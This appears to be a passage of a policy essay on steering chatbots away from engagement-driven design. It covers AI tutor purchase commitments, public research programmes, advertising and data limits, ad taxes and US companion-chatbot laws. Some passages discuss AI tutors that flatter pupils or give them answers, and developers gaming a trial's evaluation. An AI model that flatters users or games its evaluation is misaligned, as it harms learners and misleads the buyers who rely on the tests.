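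The exam must exclude AI because a chatbot can improve pupils' work without teaching them anything. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues reported a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than those without one. When they took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

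The size of the trial also affects how likely a useless tutor is to reach the 0.15 mark by luck. If there are 50 pupils in each school and the scores of pupils at the same school have a correlation of 0.05, this would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time. With only 25 schools, it would happen about 8 per cent of the time. If ten developers entered useless tutors in separate 25-school trials, the chance that at least one would pass is more than half, and that could cost the states $60 million.

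A developer could also pass a well-run trial and still miss the purpose. It could send staff to help teachers in the trial schools, then sell the tutor without that support. It could keep use below 60 minutes by cutting off the pupils who need the most help. Or it could change the underlying model after the trial, and the new version might flatter pupils or give them the answers.

Buyers can close some of these gaps. They can ban extra help, count every pupil who started the trial, and hold back part of each year's payment until the current version passes a shorter test. That test could include checks for sycophancy, scored on whether the tutor accepts a wrong answer, not on how kindly it responds. Each condition makes cheating harder but also gives honest developers more ways to lose the money.

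The 60-minute limit is probably the worst part of the offer. A fixed fee already removes the direct reward for longer use, and some pupils would benefit from more time. The more serious risk is that the developer uses the school tutor to attract children to a companion app it sells separately, where the evaluator wouldn't see how much time they spend. A ban on promoting other products to pupils, or using their data to do so, would address this better than a time limit.

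The price is also difficult to set in advance. If the computing cost of a lesson falls quickly, as it has for many existing AI abilities, much of the $20 could become profit within a year or two. The buyers could reserve the right to lower the price, but developers would then have less reason to trust the promise. The buyers could instead purchase lessons one year at a time from more developers, which would limit overpayment but offer less support for a long research project.

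### What already exists for AI

No government seems to have made an advance purchase commitment for a low-engagement tutor or health assistant, but some schemes have used parts of the idea. The closest example for tutoring is the Global Learning XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for tablet software that could teach children basic reading, writing and arithmetic without a teacher. Five finalists first received $1 million each. The organisers then tested their software for 15 months with about 2,700 children in Tanzania, and two teams shared the main prize in 2019. The prize rewarded learning rather than time spent on the tablets, and the finalists had to make their software freely available. But it was a single payment, so the winners still had to find funding for wider use.

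For health, the nearest scheme is ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme announced in December 2025. It offers regular payments to clinical organisations that use technology to treat long-term conditions, including depression and anxiety, and they receive the full amount only if enough patients reach measured health targets. The organisations can choose their own tools, and Medicare doesn't promise to buy any particular AI product. A fall in a patient's depression score would count as success even if the patient had come to rely on a chatbot for company, unless Medicare also measured that reliance.

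## Public research programmes and government purchasing

Prizes and purchase commitments require developers to find the money for research. A government can instead fund the research directly, or buy an early version of a product and let the developer learn from supplying it. The government then takes on more of the risk and has more influence over what researchers work on.

### The case for missions

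A mission-oriented programme is public funding organised around a stated practical goal, such as NASA's moon landing. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018) that governments should run more of them. The government chooses a well-defined problem, funds projects across many industries, and accepts that some will fail. She calls this "picking the willing" because the government works with any organisation prepared to tackle the problem. In her view, Germany's energy transition worked this way and pushed even steelmakers to use less material.

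Mazzucato wants governments to do more than tax harms. She argues that public agencies can create markets, and that companies invest more once they see where growth is likely to come from. Creating a market for less engagement-driven chatbots would help if companies avoid making them because nobody has shown that they can sell, but it would help much less if companies know how to build them and earn more from engagement.

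She accepts that social missions are harder than the moon landing. The economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the moon still had slums, and concluded that science and technology alone could not remove them. Loneliness poses the same difficulty, because engineers could build an excellent companion chatbot without making it easier for its users to find friends.

### Programme managers with power

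The best-known way to run such a programme comes from DARPA, which the US government founded as ARPA in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe its method in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019). DARPA hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for a few years each. A manager chooses a technical problem, designs a programme around it and looks for teams to do the research. Outside reviewers give advice, but the manager can fund a proposal that reviewers disagree about. The manager then follows the work closely, changes its milestones and can stop funding a team that falls behind. Most research funders choose projects by reviewers' scores and interfere much less afterwards.

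Azoulay and colleagues think this approach suits young technologies that could improve quickly but that companies neglect. They note that DARPA has a likely customer in the armed forces, whereas ARPA-E, the energy agency that copied it, depends on companies wanting the results. In 2020 Goldstein and colleagues compared start-ups that ARPA-E funded with similar ones that it didn't. The funded companies patented about twice as much but had no clear advantage in raising private money or finding a buyer. An agency that funded healthier chatbots would also lack a likely customer unless schools or health services agreed to use them.

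### Why critics expect waste

Critics think politics will decide which projects survive. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six US programmes to develop commercial technology. They judged four to be almost complete failures, including a supersonic airliner and the Clinch River nuclear reactor. Solar research made progress before the government cut its budget, and a successful satellite programme also lost its funding.

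Cohen and Noll argue that a large project creates jobs in many politicians' districts before anyone knows whether it works, so cancelling it is politically difficult by the time engineers find a serious fault. An agency can often keep its budget as long as it doesn't admit failure, whereas a company with a bad product loses customers. But few politicians will defend research that has no local factory, even if it goes well.

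Acemoglu agrees that top-down research often goes wrong, and cites his own work on how incentives for Chinese academics distorted their choice of topics. But he finds good evidence that industrial policy raised productivity in South Korea and Finland, where it supported broad sectors such as heavy industry. To reduce the risk of waste, Mazzucato proposes setting intermediate goals and monitoring them. Giving a manager the power to stop projects also helps, but only if politicians let her use it.

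### Radar and the moon

The Second World War was the largest test of whether public research can change the direction of innovation. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, penicillin and other urgent problems. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat traced the patents that came out of these contracts and compared combinations of place and technology, such as electronics in one county, that received more of the money with those that received less.

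Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups during the 1930s. By 1970 the heavily funded combinations produced roughly 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year. American invention as a whole also moved toward the fields the office had funded. This is strong evidence that a temporary programme can have a lasting effect on the direction of invention, as the theory predicts when path dependence is strong. The Cold War complicates the result, because the military kept buying technology from many of the same fields after 1945.

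The space race had a smaller lasting effect. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) examined American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. NASA chose contractors that were already good at what it needed, so a simple estimate of its effect would include growth that might have happened anyway. To avoid this, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills a space programme requires. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had those skills, and compared their later growth with that of other industries.

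Industries with space skills grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others, but neighbouring industries had no detectable gains and productivity hardly changed. Each dollar that NASA spent added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for general government spending, according to Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes*. The exact figure for NASA is uncertain, as Kantor and Whalley (2023) had put it at $1.60 in a working paper. They left out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, where more of the basic science probably took place.

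Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the space race mostly combined and sped up existing ideas. Radar research had many more civilian uses than a moon rocket, which may be why the wartime contracts had wider effects, although the comparison is rough because patents and factory output are different measures.

Whalley argues in the same interview that people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it. NASA put people on the moon, and by that standard the programme succeeded, whatever it did for productivity. A programme for safer chatbots could likewise be worthwhile without affecting economic growth, as long as people ended up using safer chatbots.

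### How tightly to write the brief

An official who wants a particular kind of product also has to decide how precisely to describe it. The US Air Force used to run research competitions for small companies on very narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it kept these "Conventional" competitions and added "Open" ones, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

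*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the scores determined its rank. Like Howell's earlier study of energy grants, the paper compares companies just above and just below the funding cutoff.

| Later outcome | Average across the sample | Effect of winning an Open award |
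|---|---|---|
| A further military contract, outside the grant programme | About 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points |
| At least one patent | About 11% | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | About 4% | +7 points |

Winning a Conventional award improved none of these outcomes. It did make a company more likely to win another award from the same grant programme, which suggests that some companies were specialising in grant competitions.

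The freedom in Open competitions seems to matter in itself, beyond the type of company they attract. Their applicants were younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain some of the difference, but Howell and colleagues also found benefits among companies that had previously entered Conventional competitions. Winning a Conventional competition also did lead to more patents when its topic was less specific.

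The Air Force got better results by letting companies choose the direction, which is a problem for a funder that wants to steer development. The approach suited the Air Force because almost any useful military technology would do. A funder that wants less engagement-driven products can't accept every good proposal, because some of the best would probably be for products that people find hard to stop using. It could instead specify the result it wants and leave the method open. For example, it could ask for products that help teenagers sleep more, which would allow many designs, instead of asking for a chatbot that ends conversations at 10 p.m., which might be a bad product. Howell and colleagues didn't test combining a narrow goal with a free choice of method, though their result for the less specific topics is encouraging.

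### Chinese police contracts

The most direct evidence from AI itself concerns facial recognition in China. Companies need huge numbers of face images to train their software, and those with police contracts get access to video from police street cameras. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether these contracts changed what the companies went on to make for private customers, such as systems that recognise faces in shops.

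A police contract brings a company money, prestige and political connections as well as data, so comparing companies with and without contracts wouldn't have shown which of these mattered. The researchers instead compared companies that all had police contracts. Some worked for police in areas that had bought more high-resolution cameras than the median area, and the rest worked in areas with fewer. Both groups gained a government customer, but the first gained much more data.

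Over the next three years, the companies with data-rich contracts each released about two more commercial software products than the companies with data-poor ones, and more government software as well. Before the contracts, the two groups' output had followed similar trends. Areas with many cameras may be richer or better connected, so Beraja and colleagues checked whether access to capital, local markets or officials could explain the result. They concluded that these factors could not.

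Yang told Harvard Magazine (*Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, 2022) that the likely reason is "algorithm spillover". Engineers can use the same algorithm for a police force and a shopping centre, so work for one doesn't have to take time from the other.

All these companies already worked on facial recognition, so the comparison can't show whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. It does show that a government's purchases can change what AI companies sell to everyone else, in this case toward better tools for identifying people. Such steering can serve a government while harming the people it governs. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warn that a surveillance state's demand may raise growth while distorting innovation and infringing civil liberties. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local police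 buy more facial recognition after unrest.

A democratic government might not get healthier chatbots by the same method, because government contracts may be better at spreading new abilities than restrictions on how products behave. The spillover happened because a more accurate algorithm was useful to both kinds of customer. A school might require a tutor that never urges pupils to stay online, but the developer has no commercial reason to put that restriction in its consumer app and can sell the school a separate version.

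Governments have some bargaining power. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so it evidently valued them as customers for more than the immediate revenue. An agency could ask for conditions in return, but these would protect only civil servants unless the contract also covered the public version of ChatGPT.

Governments may have more influence through the data they hold. Chatbot companies train on clicks, ratings and return visits partly because they have so much of this data. They rarely know whether a pupil passed the exam or a patient was well six months later. School systems and health services have those results, and under strict privacy rules they could let a developer train a product on them instead. The developer could also use some of what it learned about good teaching in its other products. But children and patients may not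 want a technology company to have their records.

### The price of a new research topic

Public programmes also need researchers, most of whom already specialise in a subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invites applications on topics it wants scientists to study. He estimated how the money on offer and the topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected the decision to apply.

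Similarity mattered far more than money. Being among the closest 1 per cent of matches had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a "qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of his 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). This implies that the usual funding was about $330,000 a year.

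However, Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Getting AI researchers to change topics could cost less than getting biologists to, since a biologist may need new equipment and years of preliminary results, while someone who trains models to please users can use much the same skills to train them not to flatter. But AI companies pay salaries that few universities can match. A funder would probably get more for its money by inviting work close to what researchers already do. For example, it could ask people who study recommendation algorithms to measure whether chatbot users regret their sessions, which is a smaller change for them than taking up the mathematics of AI control.

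### How large the public programmes are

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that only about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, although the number of safety papers was growing quickly. The estimate excludes work that companies don't publish and includes research on many subjects besides the effects of chatbots on their users.

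Governments have added funding for AI safety research, including through two British programmes. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as intended. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined its backers. ARIA, a British agency modelled on DARPA, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave in settings such as power grids. Neither programme focuses mainly on engagement-driven products.

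OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day, according to The Information. At $1.30 to the pound, the whole Alignment Project fund is worth $35 million, slightly less than one day of OpenAI's spending, and the two British programmes together equal about three days. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's total includes the cost of training its models and some safety research of its own. But the British money has to last for several years.

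At the rate in Myers's draft, $35 million would give 12 scientists an extra $1 million a year each for just under three years. Most areas of safety research are so small that a dozen good teams could make a visible difference to one of them, but the money would not noticeably change how the industry as a whole divides its effort.

### Would companies use the research?

Better research lowers the cost of making a product safer but doesn't change what the company earns from the less safe version. If flattery keeps people subscribed, a company could therefore turn down even a free remedy.

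In the earlier subscription example, customers paid $8 a month, 5 per cent cancelled each month, and the average customer paid $160 in total. Suppose a companion app has a million such subscribers, and a university publishes a method for removing flattery. Installing it would cost nothing but would raise monthly cancellations to 6 per cent. The average customer would then pay $133 in total, and the company would lose about $27 million over the lifetime of its current subscribers. In this invented example, the loss for one medium-sized app is about three-quarters of the Alignment Project's fund.

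Companies can also use safety research for other purposes. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach an AI system a task by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts, while a reward model learned to predict their choices. Several of the researchers worked on AI safety and wanted systems to learn goals that are hard to write down. The method later helped make ChatGPT useful. Chai used the same basic idea to train a reward model to predict which replies would keep people talking. Companies could likewise repurpose research on what users really value, for example by using a better understanding of loneliness to exploit lonely users instead of helping them.

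A safer method is most likely to reach engagement-driven products if someone outside the company can require it. A regulator can't reasonably ban inappropriate flattery until researchers have a reliable way to detect it, and a court can more easily call a design careless if a published alternative existed. The research could therefore matter even if no company adopted it voluntarily.

OpenAI has good reasons to fund research on controlling AI agents, because it would suffer if its own agents caused serious damage. It has less reason to fund a study of whether people return to ChatGPT every day out of habit or need. A public programme studying this question would do better to fund the work alone, although it would still need the company's usage records.

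## Limits on advertising and data collection: effects on apps and online content

A government could make engagement less profitable and see what companies build next, instead of paying for research they may not use. The closest tests come from apps and online video. Between 2018 and 2021, a European law, an American legal settlement and a decision by Apple threatened to reduce what developers earned from advertising, mainly by limiting the personal data that advertisers use to choose who sees an ad.

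### Less, repriced or better

Developers who earn less from advertising may produce less, charge differently, or improve the product for its users. These outcomes are easy to confuse. A fall in children's video views after a rule change could mean that they lost videos they enjoyed or that they avoided videos they would have been happier without. An app that replaces its ads with a subscription may otherwise be unchanged.

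The table shows what researchers have measured after each change, including China's limits on how long children can play online games.

| Change | Less product | Different payment | Better or worse product |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ends personalised ads on children's videos (2020) | Videos released, views | Not covered | Original content, captions, viewers' ratings |
| Apple makes apps ask before tracking people (2021) | New apps, departures, updates | Prices, in-app purchases | Users' ratings, complaints about ads |
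| EU data protection law (2018) | New apps, departures, use | Developers' reports of lost revenue | Requests for private data |
| China limits children's gaming (2019 and 2021) | Time spent playing | Not covered | School results, health |

Of the measures in the table, ratings come closest to showing whether a product improved, but they record only whether users approved of it. None of the measures shows whether people regretted the time they spent using it.

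### Children's videos on YouTube

In September 2019 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent. From January 2020, YouTube stopped personalising ads on videos "made for kids", so advertisers could target ads only by the kind of video. Some creators who had already tried turning off personalised ads saw their ad prices fall by 60 to 90 per cent. On these videos, YouTube also disabled several features that keep people watching or bring them back, including comments, notifications and autoplay on the home page.

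In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020 and compared those that made children's videos with those that didn't. According to the paper's final version, the children's channels produced 18 per cent less content than they otherwise would have. The share that was original, rather than recycled from the channel's older videos, fell by 9 per cent. Together these figures imply about a quarter less new material. Manual captioning fell by 28 per cent, viewers' ratings by 9 per cent and views by 20 per cent.

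Channels that made videos for both children and other audiences could more easily shift away from children's content. According to the 2024 draft, they cut the share of their videos aimed at children by 36 per cent. Small channels reduced their output most, while the quarter of channels with the most subscribers had no significant fall in views.

The change made all children's videos less profitable, from science lessons to disguised toy advertisements, so creators moved their effort to whatever had become relatively more profitable, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. They had no new reason to make better children's videos, and by the study's measures they made worse ones. A tax on all chatbot advertising would likewise give companies no new reason to make better chatbots.

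The 20 per cent fall in views is harder to interpret. Fewer good videos would reduce viewing, but so would the loss of autoplay and notifications. Some of the viewing those features caused may have had little value. Johnson and colleagues can't separate the effect of losing personalised ads from that of losing the other features. The fall in ratings suggests a real loss, though ratings may also have dropped because YouTube became worse at matching viewers with videos. If some children switched to general channels, the comparison group gained viewers, which would exaggerate the difference.

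Enforcement was incomplete too. *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising* (2023) describes a test in which researchers placed personalised ads on children's videos despite YouTube's promise. Disney later agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, according to Mondaq. YouTube relies partly on creators to label their videos, and creators earn more when they leave the labels off.

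In 2019, Google similarly banned targeted ads in children's Android games. Kircher and Foerderer found that developers, especially young companies that depended on advertising, then released fewer updates with new features. Developers did more work only on games that were high-quality or in high demand. Johnson and colleagues also cite research by Hui and others, who found that developers of children's apps raised their prices.

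### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask people's permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refuse. *Opt-In to Innovation?* (Nowak, Janssen and Figge, 2025) cites estimates that the share of US iPhone ads shown to trackable users fell from 73 to 18 per cent within a year. Advertisers paid 51 per cent more for those ads than for others. If prices stayed the same, average revenue per ad fell by about a fifth.

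Many people in the industry expected developers to start charging users instead. Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* tested this by comparing more than 580,000 apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's, which had no such prompt. The early version found small effects and suggested that the prompt was bringing back paid apps. A July 2026 revision, described by PPC Land, calls the shift negligible. The prompt led about 7 more apps in every 10,000 to charge for downloads and about 10 more to offer in-app purchases. The second figure is less reliable, because trends in the two stores already differed before the prompt appeared.

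The longer record doesn't show much of a shift either. Of the original Apple apps still on sale in 2025, 10.4 per cent charged for downloads, slightly down from 10.9 per cent in 2021. The share offering in-app purchases rose from 22 to 27 per cent, but these purchases were already becoming more common in both stores before Apple's change.

Few developers seem to have stopped making apps after Apple limited tracking. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared all apps in Apple's and Google's stores over the 18 months around the change. The number of new Apple apps was about 16 per cent lower than expected, mostly because of a sharp drop that reversed within weeks. Apps used about 9 per cent fewer advertising tools and 2 per cent more payment tools. Average ratings hardly changed.

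Cheyre and colleagues describe most of these effects as trivial, partly because they judge each effect against how much the outcome ordinarily varies between apps and over time. In a typical month, developers updated about 6.8 per cent of apps, and Apple's change lowered this by 0.7 percentage points. That is small compared with the difference between frequently updated and abandoned apps, but it is a drop of about a tenth. The temporary fall in new apps was too large to count as trivial even by their standard.

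Losing about a fifth of their revenue per ad was evidently not enough to make most developers abandon advertising. The 50 per cent tax that Acemoglu and Johnson proposed could still have a larger effect. Chatbot companies may also find it easier to charge users, since millions of people already pay for ChatGPT, whereas few will pay for a torch app. But a limit on tracking alone would probably affect chatbots less than it affected phone apps, because chatbot ads can be based on the conversation itself. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare running shoes can be shown a shoe ad without any data from other apps.

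### What developers redesigned

Apple's prompt affected product design in ways that counting paid apps does not show. PPC Land reports that the share of surviving apps in Kesler's sample that disclosed collecting data tied to an identified user rose from 10 to 24 per cent by 2025. Collecting names and email addresses became more common, and companies can use these to recognise a person without Apple's tracking number. Part of this rise probably reflects better disclosure, because many apps had not yet filled in Apple's privacy labels in 2021. But newer apps also collected more of this data than older ones, which is consistent with developers replacing one source of data with another.

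Apps could make up for cheaper ads by showing more of them, which would make the apps worse. Kesler checked roughly 600,000 user reviews from 2021 for signs of this and found no increase in one-star reviews that mentioned ads. This is mildly reassuring, although people may put up with extra ads without writing a review.

The clearest evidence of redesign comes from games. *Is data privacy a losing game?* (Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu, 2026) studied 5,000 leading iPhone and Android games in the United States from 2020 to 2023. Apple's change raised revenue per user in iPhone games, with little effect on the number of users. The extra revenue came from redesigned menus of in-app purchases and more major updates, not from raising prices or charging for more of the game. Fewer new games entered the market, and the largest games became more dominant.

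Players may spend more because they found more worth buying or because developers became better at persuading them to spend. Revenue is no better than session length for telling these apart. A game that relies on in-app purchases also needs players to keep coming back, so if advertising becomes less profitable, a company may pursue engagement to sell more purchases instead. The same could happen with companion chatbots that sell extra messages or virtual gifts.

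Nowak and colleagues used an AI model to read the notes that developers publish with each update and separate new features from bug fixes. Among 588,068 Apple apps, those with advertising tools released about 11 per cent more feature updates than expected after Apple announced the prompt. Developers update most apps so rarely that this amounts to one extra feature per app every 11 years. The estimate is also uncertain. When the researchers instead searched the notes for words such as "new" and "added", the increase was less than a third as large, and the trends for apps with and without advertising tools had not quite matched before the announcement.

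This result and the fall in updates that Cheyre and colleagues found could both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheyre and colleagues compared apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's, while Nowak and colleagues compared Apple apps that carried ads with Apple apps that didn't. Updates could fall across Apple's store while falling less among apps with ads. New features also aren't necessarily improvements. Nowak and colleagues count both a better search function and a reward for opening the app seven days in a row.

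Apple also had a financial interest in the change, because it takes a commission on many in-app purchases. French and Italian competition authorities have fined Apple over the prompt's design. In August 2026 Germany's competition authority made Apple's promised changes to the prompt binding and gave the company four months to make them, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe*. If more people then agree to tracking, researchers can check whether developers move back toward advertising.

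### Europe's data protection law

The largest claimed losses come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Since May 2018 it has restricted how companies use personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of annual revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and cut the number of new ones by 47 per cent.

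Janßen and colleagues worried more about the apps that developers never launched than about the third of existing apps that were lost. Losing existing apps might not matter much if hardly anyone used them, but nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have discouraged good ideas as well as bad ones. They estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32 per cent.

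The law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so there was no good comparison group. Google had also begun removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store, according to a University of Oxford (2022) response. The number of apps started to fall almost two months before the law took effect, with more than 116,000 disappearing in a single day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, after shrinking at a similar rate before it. It is therefore hard to attribute most of the losses from Google's store to the law.

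The fall in new apps is better supported, because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out can't explain it. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven also said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. But without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the 47 per cent fall would have happened anyway in a crowded market.

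Even if the law caused the whole fall, the estimated 32 per cent loss doesn't cover all of its effects on people. Janßen and colleagues leave out privacy benefits that users don't notice. They also infer an app's value from how many people use it, so a game that people wish they could stop playing counts as a benefit. Apps requested less sensitive data after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

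### Taxes on digital advertising

Limits on data reduce advertising revenue indirectly and can add legal costs that fall hardest on small developers. A tax can exempt small companies without changing data rules. The taxes governments have introduced so far are small, however, and meant mainly to raise money. In 2020 Austria began taxing digital advertising revenue at 5 per cent, and the UK began taxing the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces at 2 per cent.

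Google responded by adding surcharges of 5 per cent for ads shown in Austria and 2 per cent for ads shown in the UK. These surcharges don't settle who bears the tax, because many online ads are sold by auction and advertisers can lower their bids. If a click is worth at most $1.05 to an advertiser, the advertiser will bid up to $1.05 without a surcharge and up to $1.00 with a 5 per cent one. Google then receives less per click and so bears part of the cost. If advertisers keep bidding as before, they or their customers bear the cost, and the platform has no new reason to change its product.

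Maryland passed the first US state tax on digital advertising in 2021, to help pay for schools. It applies to companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue and at least $1 million in digital advertising revenue in Maryland, according to the order in the Maryland Tax Court's *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026). The rate rises with a company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5 to 10 per cent. On $50 million of digital advertising revenue in Maryland, a company with $200 million in worldwide revenue would owe $1.25 million, and one with $20 billion would owe $5 million.

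Companies have challenged the tax almost from the start. A lower state court struck it down, but Maryland's Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2023 because the companies should have gone through the state's tax appeals process first. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the law violated companies' right to free speech by stopping them from showing customers the tax as a separate charge.

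On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled against the state's digital ad tax itself and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock. The state had expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year, according to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). It had collected about $535.5 million by July 2026 and left the money unspent while the cases continued, according to Avalara (2026). *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the state is appealing. Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar laws in the past year, and companies are challenging those in Utah and Washington, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

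The court's reasons matter for designing a tax to steer AI products. The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act bars states from taxing online commerce if they don't tax similar offline commerce, and Maryland has no statewide tax on billboards or newspaper ads. The court also objected to a rate that depends on revenue earned outside the state. Congress could avoid both problems with a national tax, since these limits apply to states.

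A third problem is the First Amendment. In one of the three decisions, the court found that Maryland's exemption for news organisations and broadcasters violated it, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026). A tax that exempted "healthy" chatbots based on what they say might face a similar challenge, even if Congress passed it.

### China's limits on gaming

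China has tried to reduce use directly. In 2019 it limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In 2021 it restricted them to playing only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023), Zendle and colleagues found that China's playtime limits had no clear effect on heavy play. They examined more than 7 billion hours of play from August 2019 to January 2020, and counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on at least six days a week, according to PocketGamer.biz. After the 2019 rule, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play, but the researchers had decided in advance that anything below a doubling was too small to matter. They also found no meaningful change in a further check covering the 2021 rule.

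The study used about 2.4 billion player profiles, far more than China's population, so one person could have several. It covered adults as well as children, so a fall among children could be hard to see. Children could also borrow a parent's account.

Surveys of young people, by contrast, suggest that the 2021 rule reduced gaming. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that most adolescents complied and that gaming time fell among both light and heavy players. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang) used a nationally representative survey and also found a sharp fall in children's gaming, as well as less internet use overall. Children may under-report play that breaks the rules, so the true fall could be smaller. But the 2021 rule was much stricter than the earlier one, and it would be surprising if it had no effect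 on them.

Wang found no measurable improvement in school results, study effort or health. Children may have replaced games with something no more useful, or gaming may not have been harming most of them in these ways. The results don't rule out benefits for the few who played most, or other benefits such as fewer family arguments. A daily limit also gives a game company little reason to make the permitted hour more worthwhile, because the company can still have an incentive to hold a child's attention during that hour.

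## Chatbot laws, lawsuits and company responses

The new chatbot laws mostly regulate the conversation itself, including how a chatbot responds to someone in danger and, for children, whether it tries to keep them talking. Limits on playing time, by contrast, leave game companies free to fill that time however they like. Companies have also changed their chatbots after lawsuits and public complaints, sometimes before any law required it, so the laws' effect is hard to isolate.

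### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws' requirements, which the table sorts by type.

| Type of rule | States | Typical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All 12 | Tell users that they are talking to an AI, in some states repeatedly during long chats |
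| Crisis response | All 12 | Detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help |
| Protection of minors | All except New York and Rhode Island | Block sexually explicit content and give parents controls |
| Limits on design meant to prolong use | Generally the same ten, for minors only | Prevent manipulative engagement, such as points for continuing to chat, and emotional dependency |

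New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026. Hawaii's is also in force, and the other nine start in 2027. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. California lets people harmed by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon also allows suits for $1,000 per violation, and Washington enforces its rules through its general consumer protection law.

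These laws give adults little beyond disclosure and crisis response, and a plain AI label had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of warnings. The limits on prolonging use apply to minors, usually only when the company knows or has reason to know that the user is one. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

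Most of the rules for minors require "reasonable measures", so a company can defend itself by showing what precautions it took. Connecticut is stricter and bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since a language model can produce almost any text, a literal reading of its rule could keep most companion chatbots away from minors.

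### New York's list of unsafe features

New York has since passed a second law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not provide to minors. Six of them concern the relationship between the chatbot and the user:

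- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions unprompted
- using health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session

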